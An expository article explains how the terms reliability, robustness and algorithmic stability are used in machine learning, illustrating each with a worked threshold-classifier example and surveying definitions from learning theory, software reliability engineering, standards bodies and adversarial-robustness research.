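# Reliability, robustness and algorithmic stability in machine learning: what the terms mean and how they relate

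## Training sets, models and what can be changed in each

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. People then apply the rule to new cases and want to know how far to trust it. Discussions of this question mostly use three terms. *Reliability* is assurance that the rule's answers are correct under stated conditions of use. *Robustness* is how little the output of a finished rule changes when its inputs or surrounding conditions change. *Algorithmic stability* is how little the result of the learning procedure changes when someone removes or replaces one example.

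Writers use "robustness" and "reliability" inconsistently. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) uses "robustness" for a prediction's insensitivity to small changes in the input. It warns that other work, such as a 2021 draft taxonomy of AI risk from NIST, the American standards agency, uses "robustness" for how well a model works in other settings and "reliability" for the insensitivity to small changes. A reader of both documents could easily mistake this difference in vocabulary for a disagreement about facts.

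Much of the confusion has a simple cause, and it shows up even in a task small enough to work by hand.

### A learning problem with four examples

An input is a number between 0 and 10, and every value is equally likely. The correct label is 1 if the number is 5 or more, and 0 otherwise. The computer is not given the cutoff of 5, only four examples: 2 and 4.5, labelled 0, and 7.5 and 9, labelled 1.

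The learning procedure puts a threshold midway between the highest example with label 0 and the lowest example with label 1. Those examples are 4.5 and 7.5, so the threshold is 6. The resulting rule answers 1 for every number from 6 upwards and 0 for every number below 6. It is right on all four examples, but it answers 0 instead of 1 for numbers from 5 up to 6, which make up 10% of the inputs.

Any threshold between 4.5 and 7.5 would fit the examples equally well, but the midpoint is the farthest from the nearest example on either side (1.5). Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call this distance the margin. They want a large margin because new cases will probably resemble the training cases, so few of them should fall on the wrong side of a boundary that is far from the training cases. The procedure is sensible, but the two examples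 nearest to 5 happen to be unevenly spaced around it.

### Names for the parts

The four labelled numbers are the *training set*, S. In general, S holds n pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n), each an input with its label. The midpoint procedure is the *learning algorithm*, A, which takes a training set and returns a *model*. The model, also called a "predictor", "classifier" or "hypothesis", is a fixed function f = A(S) that maps an input to an answer. Here it is the threshold at 6. In a neural network, the learning algorithm sets the network's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, which determine the function. In everyday speech, "the algorithm" covers both A and f, even though A finishes running before anyone uses f.

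The *correct answer* for an input is the one that the task's specification or the true label assigns to it. In the example, the specification determines it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes two cases. In the realizable case, every label equals the value of a target function that the learning algorithm could return. With noisy labels, only the average label at each input matches the target function, so a label in the training set is evidence about the correct answer but may differ from it. The four-example problem is realizable because the algorithm could have returned a threshold at 5. The error between 5 and 6 comes entirely from the limited information in four examples.

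A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. For yes-or-no tasks, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For numerical predictions, a common one is the squared difference between the prediction and the correct value. Zhao warns that a loss rarely captures everything people care about, and that a network with a small loss may still be unfair or badly calibrated (its stated confidence may not match how often it is right).

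Averaging the loss gives two different figures, depending on the cases over which one averages:

R(f) = the average loss of f over new cases from the distribution of inputs

R_S(f) = the average loss of f over the n examples in S

R(f) is the *expected error* and R_S(f) is the *training error*. The *generalisation gap* is R(f) − R_S(f). The threshold at 6 has an expected error of 10% and a training error of zero, so its gap is 10 percentage points. Calculating R(f) exactly requires knowing the whole distribution of inputs. That is easy for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10 but impossible for inputs such as photographs, so practitioners estimate R(f) on examples kept out of training.

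Rearranging the definition shows that expected error equals training error plus the gap. Hardt and Recht call this tautological yet important, since an engineer who has made the training error small has only the gap left to worry about. There is also reason to expect the gap to be positive. Zhao points out that for a model fixed in advance, the gap averages to zero over random training sets. This no longer holds for A(S), because the algorithm chose that model using the same examples that are used to measure its training error.

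The term "generalization error" has two meanings. Hardt and Recht list it, along with "excess risk", as another name for the gap between empirical error and expected error, and Zhao also uses it for this difference. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) use it for the expected error itself. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) follows that older usage and calls the difference the "generalization gap". A small bound on "generalization error" can therefore mean that the model is rarely wrong, or only that it does about as badly on new cases as on the training data.

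### One phrase, two inputs

The phrase "insensitive to small changes in its input" can describe a learning algorithm, whose input is a training set, or a model, whose input is a single case.

For the midpoint procedure, the phrase concerns how the threshold changes if 4.5 is removed from the training set or replaced with another number. For the threshold at 6, it concerns whether a user who enters 8.1 instead of 8 gets the same answer. The model may change in the first question, but in the second it stays fixed and only the user's input changes. Both questions are about a function that should react little to a small change. Mathematicians have long called such functions stable or robust, with little distinction between the two words, so both words are used for both questions.

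Bousquet and Elisseeff draw on sensitivity analysis, the study of how changes in a system's inputs affect its outputs, to ask how changes in the composition of the training set influence the function that the algorithm produces. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) instead uses "stability" to mean robustness to changes in a network's input. Its "stability objective" adds a penalty during training whenever the network's output on an input x differs from its output on a slightly distorted copy of x. Hardt and Recht discuss the margin under the heading "Margin and stability" and describe it as a measure of robustness, namely how far a training input could shift before a given model misclassified it. The model stays fixed in this case, even though the shifted inputs are training data.

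A third meaning of "the input" is the network's initial parameters, the values from which training starts. Summers and Dinneen (2021) use this meaning in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, borrowing the term "stability" from numerical computing. They state their usage explicitly and note that learning theory uses "stability" differently.

Security researchers have separate names for adversarial changes to test inputs and to training data, but there is no equally clear pair of terms for non-hostile changes. In Zhao's account, an *evasion* attack leaves the trained classifier unchanged and searches for a harmful change near one test input, while a *poisoning* attack corrupts the data before training and so reaches the learning algorithm "through its input sample".

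### Four things that can vary

Training sets and cases are not the only things that can change between one answer and the next. Many learning algorithms make random choices while they run, and many models now in use, language models above all, produce their answers partly by chance. With r for the random choices in training and u for those made at use, everything behind a single answer fits on one line:

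answer = A(S, r)(x, u)

The learning algorithm takes S and r and produces a model, which takes x and u and produces an answer. Each of these four inputs can vary while the other three stay fixed.

| What varies | A typical change | The usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, S | Drop or replace one example | Algorithmic stability |
| Training randomness, r | Train again on the same examples with a new random seed | Run-to-run variation (no settled term) |
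| Input or conditions at use, x | Reword the question | Robustness |
| Sampling randomness at use, u | Ask the same question again | Consistency |

Reliability has no row because it concerns whether the answer is correct, and every term in the table concerns how much something moves.

**Training data.** Another person collecting four examples would almost certainly get different ones. Bousquet and Elisseeff name two sources of randomness in the data: the sampling that decides which cases enter the training set, and noise in measuring an input or its label. They focus on sampling.

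**Training randomness.** Summers and Dinneen list several sources of randomness in training a neural network: the random initial parameters, the shuffled order of the examples, random alterations such as flipping an image, methods such as dropout that switch off random parts of the network during training, and low-level software that trades exact repeatability for speed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) adds the search for good settings of the training procedure. It also includes the choice of data split, which makes sense for estimating performance but mixes changes to S with changes to r, since a new split, unlike a new order, changes which examples the algorithm sees.

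Changing r can change many of a classifier's individual predictions while barely changing its accuracy. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 small image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset, holding every source of randomness fixed except one, and repeated this for each source and for several combinations. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points whichever source they varied, yet two classifiers from the same group gave different answers on more than 10% of the test images.

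They then looked for the smallest change that would do this. In an otherwise identical training run, they altered one initial parameter by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85%; by the end of training, they were 90.12% and 90.0%. Over many runs, this one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as any of the other sources. That explains why the sources have such similar effects, since any change to the parameters, however small, sets off the same divergence.

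These were small networks, and there is less evidence for language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for a model with 300 million parameters, which is also small by current standards. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. With five models per setting, these estimates are too rough to rank the sources of variation, but they fit the pattern that Summers and Dinneen found.

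Theorists who study changes in the training set S must also account for the algorithm's internal randomness r. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the formal definitions of stability from deterministic algorithms to randomised ones. Zhao's treatment averages over r when the algorithm is randomised. Both still concern the effect of changing S, not the effect of changing r.

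**Input and conditions at use.** *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are systems that are built on language models and use software tools to carry out tasks. Both an agent's instructions and its surroundings can change. A user may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", a database may return its columns in a different order, or a tool may time out. The symbol x has to stand for both the instructions and the surroundings. A change that leaves the correct answer the same, as the first two do, is an *answer-preserving perturbation*. The change from 4.9 to 5.1 in the running example is just as small, but it does not preserve the answer.

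**Sampling randomness at use.** A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random. The model is still a fixed function, but the text the user sees depends on the draw. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) asks whether the same task, run several times, gives the same outcome by a similar route. To measure how consistent the outcomes are, Rabanser and colleagues run each task repeatedly, take the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

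The running example has neither kind of randomness. The same four numbers always give a threshold of 6, and that threshold always gives the same answer for the same input, so only S and x can vary.

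## Reliability as assurance of a correct answer

The threshold model always returns 0 for an input of 5.5, although the correct answer is 1. It also returns 0 for 5.4 and 5.6. Measuring how much the model's answers vary would not reveal the error, but assessing the model under a definition of reliability that includes correctness would. Such definitions apply to different things, such as a single prediction, a model as used by a particular person, or the learning algorithm that produced the model. The same threshold can therefore be rated good under one definition and poor under another.

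### A single prediction

Kukar and Kononenko (2002), in *Reliable Classifications with Machine Learning*, define the reliability of a classification as the estimated probability that it is the right one. For an input x_i and the class y_i that the model predicts,

Rel(y_i) = P(y_i is the true class of x_i)

They want a figure for each case because an average over all cases gives little assurance to someone who must act on one of them, such as a doctor with a patient. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, make the same criticism of average error on held-out examples. A model with a low average error can still make large errors on some types of input, and the average gives no assurance once the model is used on inputs that differ from those in training.

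*Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) describes pointwise reliability as the degree of trust that a single prediction is correct. Its formula for this trust is the probability that the predicted class equals the true one. The usage comes partly from Saria and Subbaswamy, who applied three principles of reliability engineering to machine learning: preventing failures during development, identifying them during use, and repairing the model when they occur. Pointwise reliability helps identify failures during use, since a system can withhold a prediction that scores too low.

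The probability of a correct answer can depend on what the assessor knows. The threshold model gets 5.5 wrong, so in one sense the probability that its answer is correct is zero. But suppose an assessor knows only the four training examples and initially considers every cutoff from 0 to 10 equally likely. The examples rule out everything except cutoffs between 4.5 and 7.5. The model's answer for 5.5 is right if the cutoff lies above 5.5, which covers two-thirds of the remaining range, so the assessor should give the prediction a reliability of 67%. For an input of 3 the figure is 100%, and for an input of 6 it is 50%. With more examples, the figure for 5.5 would fall towards zero. Where labels are noisy, some uncertainty would remain even for an assessor who knew everything about the task.

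A classifier's confidence in a prediction is a poor substitute for an estimate of the prediction's reliability. Nicora and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives a patient a 0.89 probability of having a tumour and therefore predicts "positive", while a separate assessment gives that prediction a reliability of only 0.7. Kukar and Kononenko point out that anyone can make any classifier output probabilities by assigning 1 to whichever class it predicts. Reliability estimates can fail too. Kukar and Kononenko's method retrains the model with the new case included and measures how much its output changes. At first it gave a perfect score to any classifier that puts every case in one class, such as one that labels every patient ill, so they had to multiply the score by an estimate of how often the model is right when it predicts that class.

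### A model in use

Software engineers have long assessed whole programs in a similar way. They start from the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. Each occasion on which the system has to respond is a *demand*. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this approach to language models and sets out the basic formula for the *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD:

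PFD = Σ_x P_op(x) · O(x, f(x))

P_op(x) is the probability that a demand consists of input x. O(x, f(x)) is 1 if the response f(x) is a failure and 0 otherwise. Engineers call the procedure that decides this the *oracle*. The term PFD comes from IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that applies it only to dangerous failures of a safety function, but the formula works for any definition of failure. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, PFD equals the expected error R(f) over the inputs that a particular user supplies.

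Xingyu Zhao gives two reasons for using probability to describe a fixed program's failures, even though the program fails on the same inputs every time. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger failures, and nobody knows exactly which inputs will arrive.

The figure 1 − PFD is the probability that the next demand succeeds. Reliability in the full engineering sense covers a longer stretch of use. For language models, Xingyu Zhao takes the definition from HIP-LLM, a framework by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues: the probability of failure-free operation over a specified number of future tasks, drawn independently from a given operational profile. For N tasks this is

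(1 − PFD)^N

The reliability of the threshold at 6 depends on the numbers a user enters. The model is wrong only for numbers from 5 up to 6. For a user whose numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, it is 90% reliable on a single demand, and the probability of ten right answers in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For a user whose numbers are spread evenly from 4 to 7, one-third of the inputs fall in the faulty range, so the model is about 67% reliable on a single demand, and the probability of ten right answers in a row is below 2%. For a user who never enters a number below 6, the model is always right.

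Xingyu Zhao argues that a language model has no single reliability, because users bring different mixtures of tasks and may also disagree about what counts as a failure. An awkward phrase in an email might be a failure for one user and irrelevant to another. To illustrate the effect of the task mixture, he cites the HIP-LLM evaluation, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension tasks and 55.2% on another. If these scores are averaged by each task's share of use, a user with nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would get right answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mixture about 59%. A single average score could therefore mislead both users, although these mixtures, like those in the evaluation, are illustrative and can't be used to estimate how much real users differ.

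The number of faults in a system is a poor indicator of its reliability. Xingyu Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about one-third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

For the same reason, a test that is good at finding faults can be bad at measuring reliability. A tester who tries only numbers between 5 and 6 will find the threshold model's flaw immediately, but will see the model fail every time when it fails on only 10% of the first user's inputs. Many language model benchmarks are similar because their designers deliberately choose hard tasks. Their results can still help an assessor who knows how the test inputs were sampled and can reweight them to match the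 operational profile, provided the test covers everything users will ask.

#### How much evidence is enough

Reliability as *assurance* requires both a low failure rate and grounds for believing that the rate is low. Xingyu Zhao illustrates this with an imaginary customer-support system that handles billing disputes. The operator will accept the system only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5% per conversation. The rate estimated from tests is 1.8%, but the upper end of the interval is 2.9%. The operator should therefore not accept the system on this evidence, even though the true rate may well be below 2.5%.

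If the true failure rate were 2.5%, n independent tests would contain no failures with probability 0.975^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 119. To meet the criterion with no failures, an operator therefore needs at least 119 conversations, all drawn from the real operational profile and all judged correctly.

The 35% figure assumes that the ten inputs are independent. Suppose instead that the first user picks one number at random and enters it ten times. The probability of ten right answers is then 90%, because the answers are either all right or all wrong. The expected share of right answers is the same in both cases. Conversations with a language model can be linked in similar ways, through a shared customer, a shared document or earlier turns in the same exchange, and Xingyu Zhao warns that 2,000 such observations may hold much less information than 2,000 independent trials. He presents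 his scheme for handling these problems as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated it as a whole. It is hard to dispute that user-specific reliability follows from the definition, but it is still unclear whether an assessor can learn a real user's profile well enough to calculate it.

An operational profile also describes ordinary use, which an attacker has no reason to imitate. Someone who wants wrong answers from the threshold model will enter 5.5 repeatedly. Xingyu Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs worst-case reasoning.

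### A learning algorithm that may decline to answer

An older definition from learning theory does not depend on users. The usual standard for learning from examples, "probably approximately correct" learning, requires the learning algorithm to return, with high probability, a model that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, started from this standard but wanted a model that is never wrong, so they allowed it to output "I don't know" as well as "Yes" and "No". They called a learning algorithm *reliable* if the model it returns outputs "Yes" only when the correct answer is yes and "No" only when it is no.

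Rivest and Sloan note that reliability alone is easy to achieve. A learning algorithm can ignore the examples and return a program that says "I don't know" to every input. This program satisfies the definition, which forbids wrong answers but doesn't require right ones. To rule it out, Rivest and Sloan added a second condition, usefulness, which requires that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program says "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of inputs. Reliability must hold for every possible input, while usefulness is an average over the distribution that supplies the examples.

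To guarantee a correct answer, the program keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data, a set called the *version space*. If all the candidates agree about an input, their answer must be right, because the true rule is one of them. If they disagree, the program outputs "I don't know". For complicated rules the list of candidates would be impossibly long, so Rivest and Sloan had a teacher break the rule into simple parts and teach one part per lesson, with a short list of candidates for each. In their example, the American tax definition of a dependent, the program might never learn how to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died, but it would answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

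The four training examples in the running problem are consistent with every cutoff between 4.5 and 7.5. Models with these cutoffs all predict 0 up to 4.5 and 1 from 7.5 upwards, but their predictions differ in between. A reliable learning algorithm would therefore return a model that abstains between 4.5 and 7.5, whereas the midpoint procedure returns one that still predicts 0 or 1 there.

| Model | Inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10 | Inputs spread evenly from 4 to 7 |
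|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 6 | 90% right, 10% wrong | 67% right, 33% wrong |
| Model that abstains | 70% right, none wrong, 30% unanswered | 17% right, none wrong, 83% unanswered |

The threshold model loses its accuracy when we move from the first user to the second. The abstaining model loses most of its usefulness but still gives no wrong answers.

Which model is more reliable depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. Rivest and Sloan say that it does not, so only the abstaining model is reliable in their sense. An engineer whose specification requires an answer to every demand would count each abstention as a failure and rate the abstaining model 70% reliable for the first user, compared with 90% for the threshold model. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* suggests that abstaining may be better than a wrong prediction in medical diagnosis. Abstaining may be worse than a wrong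 prediction in a system that must act within a second.

The choice also affects how people judge language models. Zhou and colleagues (2024), whose work Xingyu Zhao describes, classified answers from three older model families as correct, avoidant or incorrect. Models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers more often, some of which human participants overlooked. These models improved if only correct answers are counted, but by Rivest and Sloan's standard the additional wrong answers would matter more.

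The guarantee of no wrong answers depends on the assumption that the true rule is among the candidates. Suppose the correct label in the running problem were 1 from 5 upwards, except between 8 and 8.5, where it was 0. No single threshold matches that rule. The four examples would be unchanged, so the "reliable" model would still answer 1 for 8.2, incorrectly. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* drops the assumption and weakens the guarantee from never being wrong to almost never being wrong.

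#### When someone alters the input

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to inputs that an adversary may have changed. For each input, the learned model either abstains or returns an answer with a *reliability radius*, η. The answer is correct if the true rule is among the candidates and the adversary has moved the input by less than η.

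"Correct" can mean two things here. If an attack changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, the correct label is that of the original input. Under this meaning, the radius in the running problem is the distance from the input to the zone where the candidates disagree. All the candidates label numbers below 4.5 as 0, so an input of 4 has a radius of 0.5 and an input of 2 has a radius of 2.5. Balcan and colleagues prove that no algorithm with this kind of guarantee can offer a larger radius than theirs at any input.

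The change may instead alter the correct answer, in which case the model should label the number it actually received. The size of the change then doesn't matter, because if all the candidates agree on the label for that number, the label is correct wherever the number came from.

Balcan and colleagues contrast their guarantee with *certified robustness*, which means only that a model's answer will not change when someone perturbs its input within a given distance. A model that always answers 0 has certified robustness at every input. Their guarantee also requires the answer to be correct, so always giving the same answer is not enough to meet it.

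### The same word in standards, forecasting and psychology

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the agency's framework for managing AI risk, comes close to the software engineers' usage. It adopts an international standard that defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions, and it describes the goal as "overall correctness" under expected use. This definition covers more than correct answers, since a system may also have to respond quickly or stay online. It can also be more lenient. If the specification allows one wrong answer in ten, the threshold model performs as required for the first user. The definition includes no numerical measure, so an assessor still has to supply an operational profile and a failure criterion to test a system's reliability. A draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards does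 mention operational profiles in describing how to assess the reliability of AI systems.

Other standards use shorter wording that leaves more room for interpretation. Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the term as "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". A reader who focuses on "consistent" will take this to mean repeatability, but "intended" excludes a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

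Weather forecasters use "reliability" for what machine-learning researchers call *calibration*, as Nicora and colleagues point out. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Calibrated probabilities can still be useless. A model that gives every number from 0 to 10 a 50% chance of having the label 1 is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of those inputs have that label, but it gives 1 and 9 the same probability. For the user whose numbers lie between 4 and 7, two-thirds of the correct labels are 1, so the same forecast is no longer calibrated. Calibration does matter to pointwise reliability, because about 70% of the predictions that an assessor marks as 70% reliable should turn out to be right. This makes the assessor's marks believable but does not improve the predictions.

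In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, *test-retest reliability* is the agreement between the scores that the same people get when they take the same test twice. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high would pass this check perfectly, and so would the threshold model on 5.5. Psychologists use a separate term, *validity*, for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, so they can call an instrument reliable but invalid. Engineers include correct performance in reliability itself, so an engineer who requires accurate readings would call the same instrument unreliable. Repeating a question to a language model and comparing the answers is a test-retest check, and it measures consistency.

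NIST's draft *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), mentioned at the start, also draws on the psychologists' meaning. It defines reliability as insensitivity to small input changes and freedom from measurement bias, by analogy with the social sciences, where the term covers both statistical noise and whether the data reflect what the user meant to measure. It suggests Fleiss' kappa as one possible measure, a statistic for how far several raters agree beyond chance, whether or not their answers are true. The bias condition does bring in some concern with correctness, since a threshold set one unit too high is a biased instrument. By 2023, NIST had replaced this definition with the one about performing as required, which does not mention small input changes.

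## Robustness of a trained model

In machine learning, *robustness* usually means that small changes to a model's input have little effect on its output. Researchers also use the word in other ways, for example to describe a medical classifier that stays accurate after a hospital buys new X-ray machines. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, note that the term is missing from the indexes of three influential machine-learning textbooks, and propose one definition to cover its different uses.

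In their definition, the *target* is what should stay the same and the *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the set of changes to the modifier that count, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

d(T, T when someone sets M to m) ≤ α

Here d is the distance between two states of the target, and α is the tolerance.

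Calling the threshold model "robust" is therefore uninformative unless we specify these four things. If the target is the model's prediction, the modifier is the user's number, the domain is changes of up to 0.5, and the tolerance is zero, then the model is robust at 8 but not at 5.8, since 6.1 gets a different answer. If the domain includes changes of up to 3, the model is not robust at 8 either. The target could instead be accuracy, with the mixture of inputs as the modifier. Moving from the user with numbers between 0 and 10 to the user with numbers between 4 and 7 lowers accuracy from 90% to 67%, which is within a tolerance of 25 percentage points but not within a tolerance of 10.

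Freiesleben and Grote think the application has to determine the domain and tolerance. A tool that supports clinical decisions needs a smaller tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A domain containing every possible change would be useless, because every model does badly on some distribution of inputs. Within the chosen domain, all changes count equally, so a model with a single failure is not robust, even if that failure is very unlikely in practice.

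Robustness in this sense is not always desirable. Freiesleben and Grote mention saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image influenced a model's answer. Some of these maps hardly change when researchers alter the model, which suggests the maps reveal little about it.

The definition covers algorithmic stability if the training data is the modifier. Xu and Mannor's "algorithmic robustness" also involves the training data. The definitions below keep the trained model fixed.

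### Definitions for a fixed model

**Constant prediction.** Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, use the standard definition. A classifier f is robust at an input x, with radius r, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r

The inputs within distance r of x form a "ball" around it. In the running example, the ball of radius 0.5 around 8 is the interval from 7.5 to 8.5. The prediction can flip only for numbers between 5.5 and 6.5, which are within 0.5 of the threshold. They make up 10% of the inputs, so the model is robust at the other 90%.

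This definition does not involve the correct answer, so a model can be both robust and wrong, as this one is at 5.2. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) calls this kind of invariance "stability" and measures it separately from accuracy.

**Robust accuracy.** To bring correctness in, Brau and colleagues measure the probability that a prediction is both right and robust:

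Acc(f, r) = P(f(X) = Y and f is robust at X with radius r)

The threshold model gives wrong answers for inputs from 5 up to 6, and a change of at most 0.5 can flip its answer for inputs between 5.5 and 6.5. Together these ranges cover 15% of the inputs, so its robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is 85%. At radius zero, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy, which researchers call *clean accuracy*. Some theorists use *astuteness* to mean giving the right answer throughout a ball.

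The formula compares every prediction in the ball with the label of the original input, even when the perturbation changes the correct answer. A perfect model, with its threshold at 5, therefore has a robust accuracy of only 90%, because it correctly changes its answer between 4.9 and 5.1. Researchers who work with images try to avoid this problem by choosing changes too small to alter what a person would see.

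**Probabilistic robustness.** Instead of requiring every nearby input to get the same prediction, one can measure the share that do:

P(f(x + δ) = f(x)), where δ is a random change to the input

For an input of 5.8 and changes spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the prediction stays the same for 70% of changes, because the model outputs 0 for values from 5.3 up to 6. The average over all inputs is 97.5%. Random changes therefore flip 2.5% of predictions, whereas choosing the worst change for each input can flip 10%.

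The difference is much larger for images. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the boundary between two predicted classes is flat near the picture. Only the part of a change that points straight towards the boundary brings the picture closer to it, and in a random change that part is typically about 1/√3072, or 1/55, of the total length. An attacker can make the entire change in that direction. As Brau and colleagues note, harmful perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. A model can therefore cope well with camera noise and still be easy to attack.

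**Performance under distribution shift.** Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adapt Freiesleben and Grote's definition to predictive performance. They call a deployed model robust if changes in its input data, within a specified domain, do not reduce its performance below a permitted level. Individual predictions may change as long as enough are correct.

One measure they describe is a *robustness score*, the accuracy on changed data divided by the accuracy on the original data. A score of 1 means that accuracy has not changed. The threshold model's accuracy falls from 90% for the first user to 67% for the second, so it scores 0.74. A model that always answers 1 is right for 50% of the first user's inputs and 67% of the second's, so it scores 1.33. The two models are equally accurate for the second user, but the model that always answers 1 scores higher because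 it was less accurate for the first. This is one reason Freiesleben and Grote think robustness is worth analysing only for models that already do well under training conditions.

*Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy predicted from its accuracy on the original data, based on other models' results. *Mean corruption error* covers several kinds of image damage, such as noise, at five levels of severity. It divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network used as a common reference, and averages the results.

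### Attacks and certificates

In one dimension, anyone can see how far an input lies from the threshold. For a neural network that takes thousands of numbers, researchers can usually only put bounds on the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different prediction. If an *attack*, a search for such an input, succeeds at distance 0.3, the true distance is at most 0.3. A *certificate* is a proof that no such input exists within a stated distance. Thus

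certified radius ≤ true distance to a different prediction ≤ distance of a successful attack

The same applies to robust accuracy over a test set. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. Someone who tests the threshold model at 5.8 by trying only smaller numbers will never see the prediction flip, although the threshold is just 0.2 higher. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern of this kind with neural networks, in which researchers show that a new defence works against known attacks, and stronger or better-tuned attacks then defeat it.

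A typical attack on an image classifier calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, then shifts the pixels in the direction that increases it. The attack brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original and repeats these steps. *AutoAttack*, now the usual test, combines four attacks so that a defence tuned against one of them is less likely to pass. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four. Two use the method above with different losses, and a third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and needs no information about the network's internals.

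Details of the test still affect the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the boundary-searching attack as too weak to matter and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on the public leaderboard.

A model can be hard to attack even though nobody can certify its robustness. *Adversarial training*, in which the learning algorithm trains on attacked versions of its examples, often produces such models. Conversely, the exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary is easy to calculate but may be tiny.

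In principle, a *complete verifier* gives exact answers. It is a program that either proves a model robust at a given radius or returns a counterexample. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that deciding between these two outcomes is NP-complete for common neural networks, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. Practical verifiers therefore sometimes return "unknown".

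### A radius from the margin

Another way to obtain a certificate is to build a network whose sensitivity has a known limit. Suppose that a two-class model computes a score F(x) and predicts 1 if the score is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the score never changes by more than L times the distance that the input moves:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

The number L is a *Lipschitz constant*, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. For the prediction to flip, the score must reach or cross zero, so it must change by at least |F(x)|. The inequality says that the input then has to move by at least |F(x)|/L. The prediction is therefore constant at every distance below

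r = |F(x)| / L

For the running example, let F(x) = x − 6, which has a Lipschitz constant L of 1. At 8, the score is 2 and the radius is 2, exactly the distance to the threshold. Multiplying the score by 10 leaves the radius unchanged, because L rises by the same factor. If an engineer knows only that L is at most 4, the formula gives a radius of 0.5, which is valid but a quarter of the true distance. At 5.2, the score is −0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8 even though the model's answer is wrong.

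With more than two classes, the model computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. The *margin* M is the highest score minus the second highest. If L limits the change in the whole list of scores, measured as a straight-line distance, the radius is

r = M / (√2 · L)

The factor of √2 arises because the leading score can fall while the second rises. When the input moves a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L·r. The gap M between the top two scores closes fastest if this movement is split equally between them, with each changing by L·r/√2. The gap then shrinks by √2·L·r and reaches zero when r = M/(√2·L).

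For ordinary neural networks, a useful value of L is hard to find. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid limit, but usually a very loose one. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, even if the network never stretches any distance by nearly that much. Designers therefore build layers with constants of at most 1 and train the network to produce large margins.

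A large margin does not ensure robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is also small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was guaranteed to keep its prediction within a distance of about 0.24.

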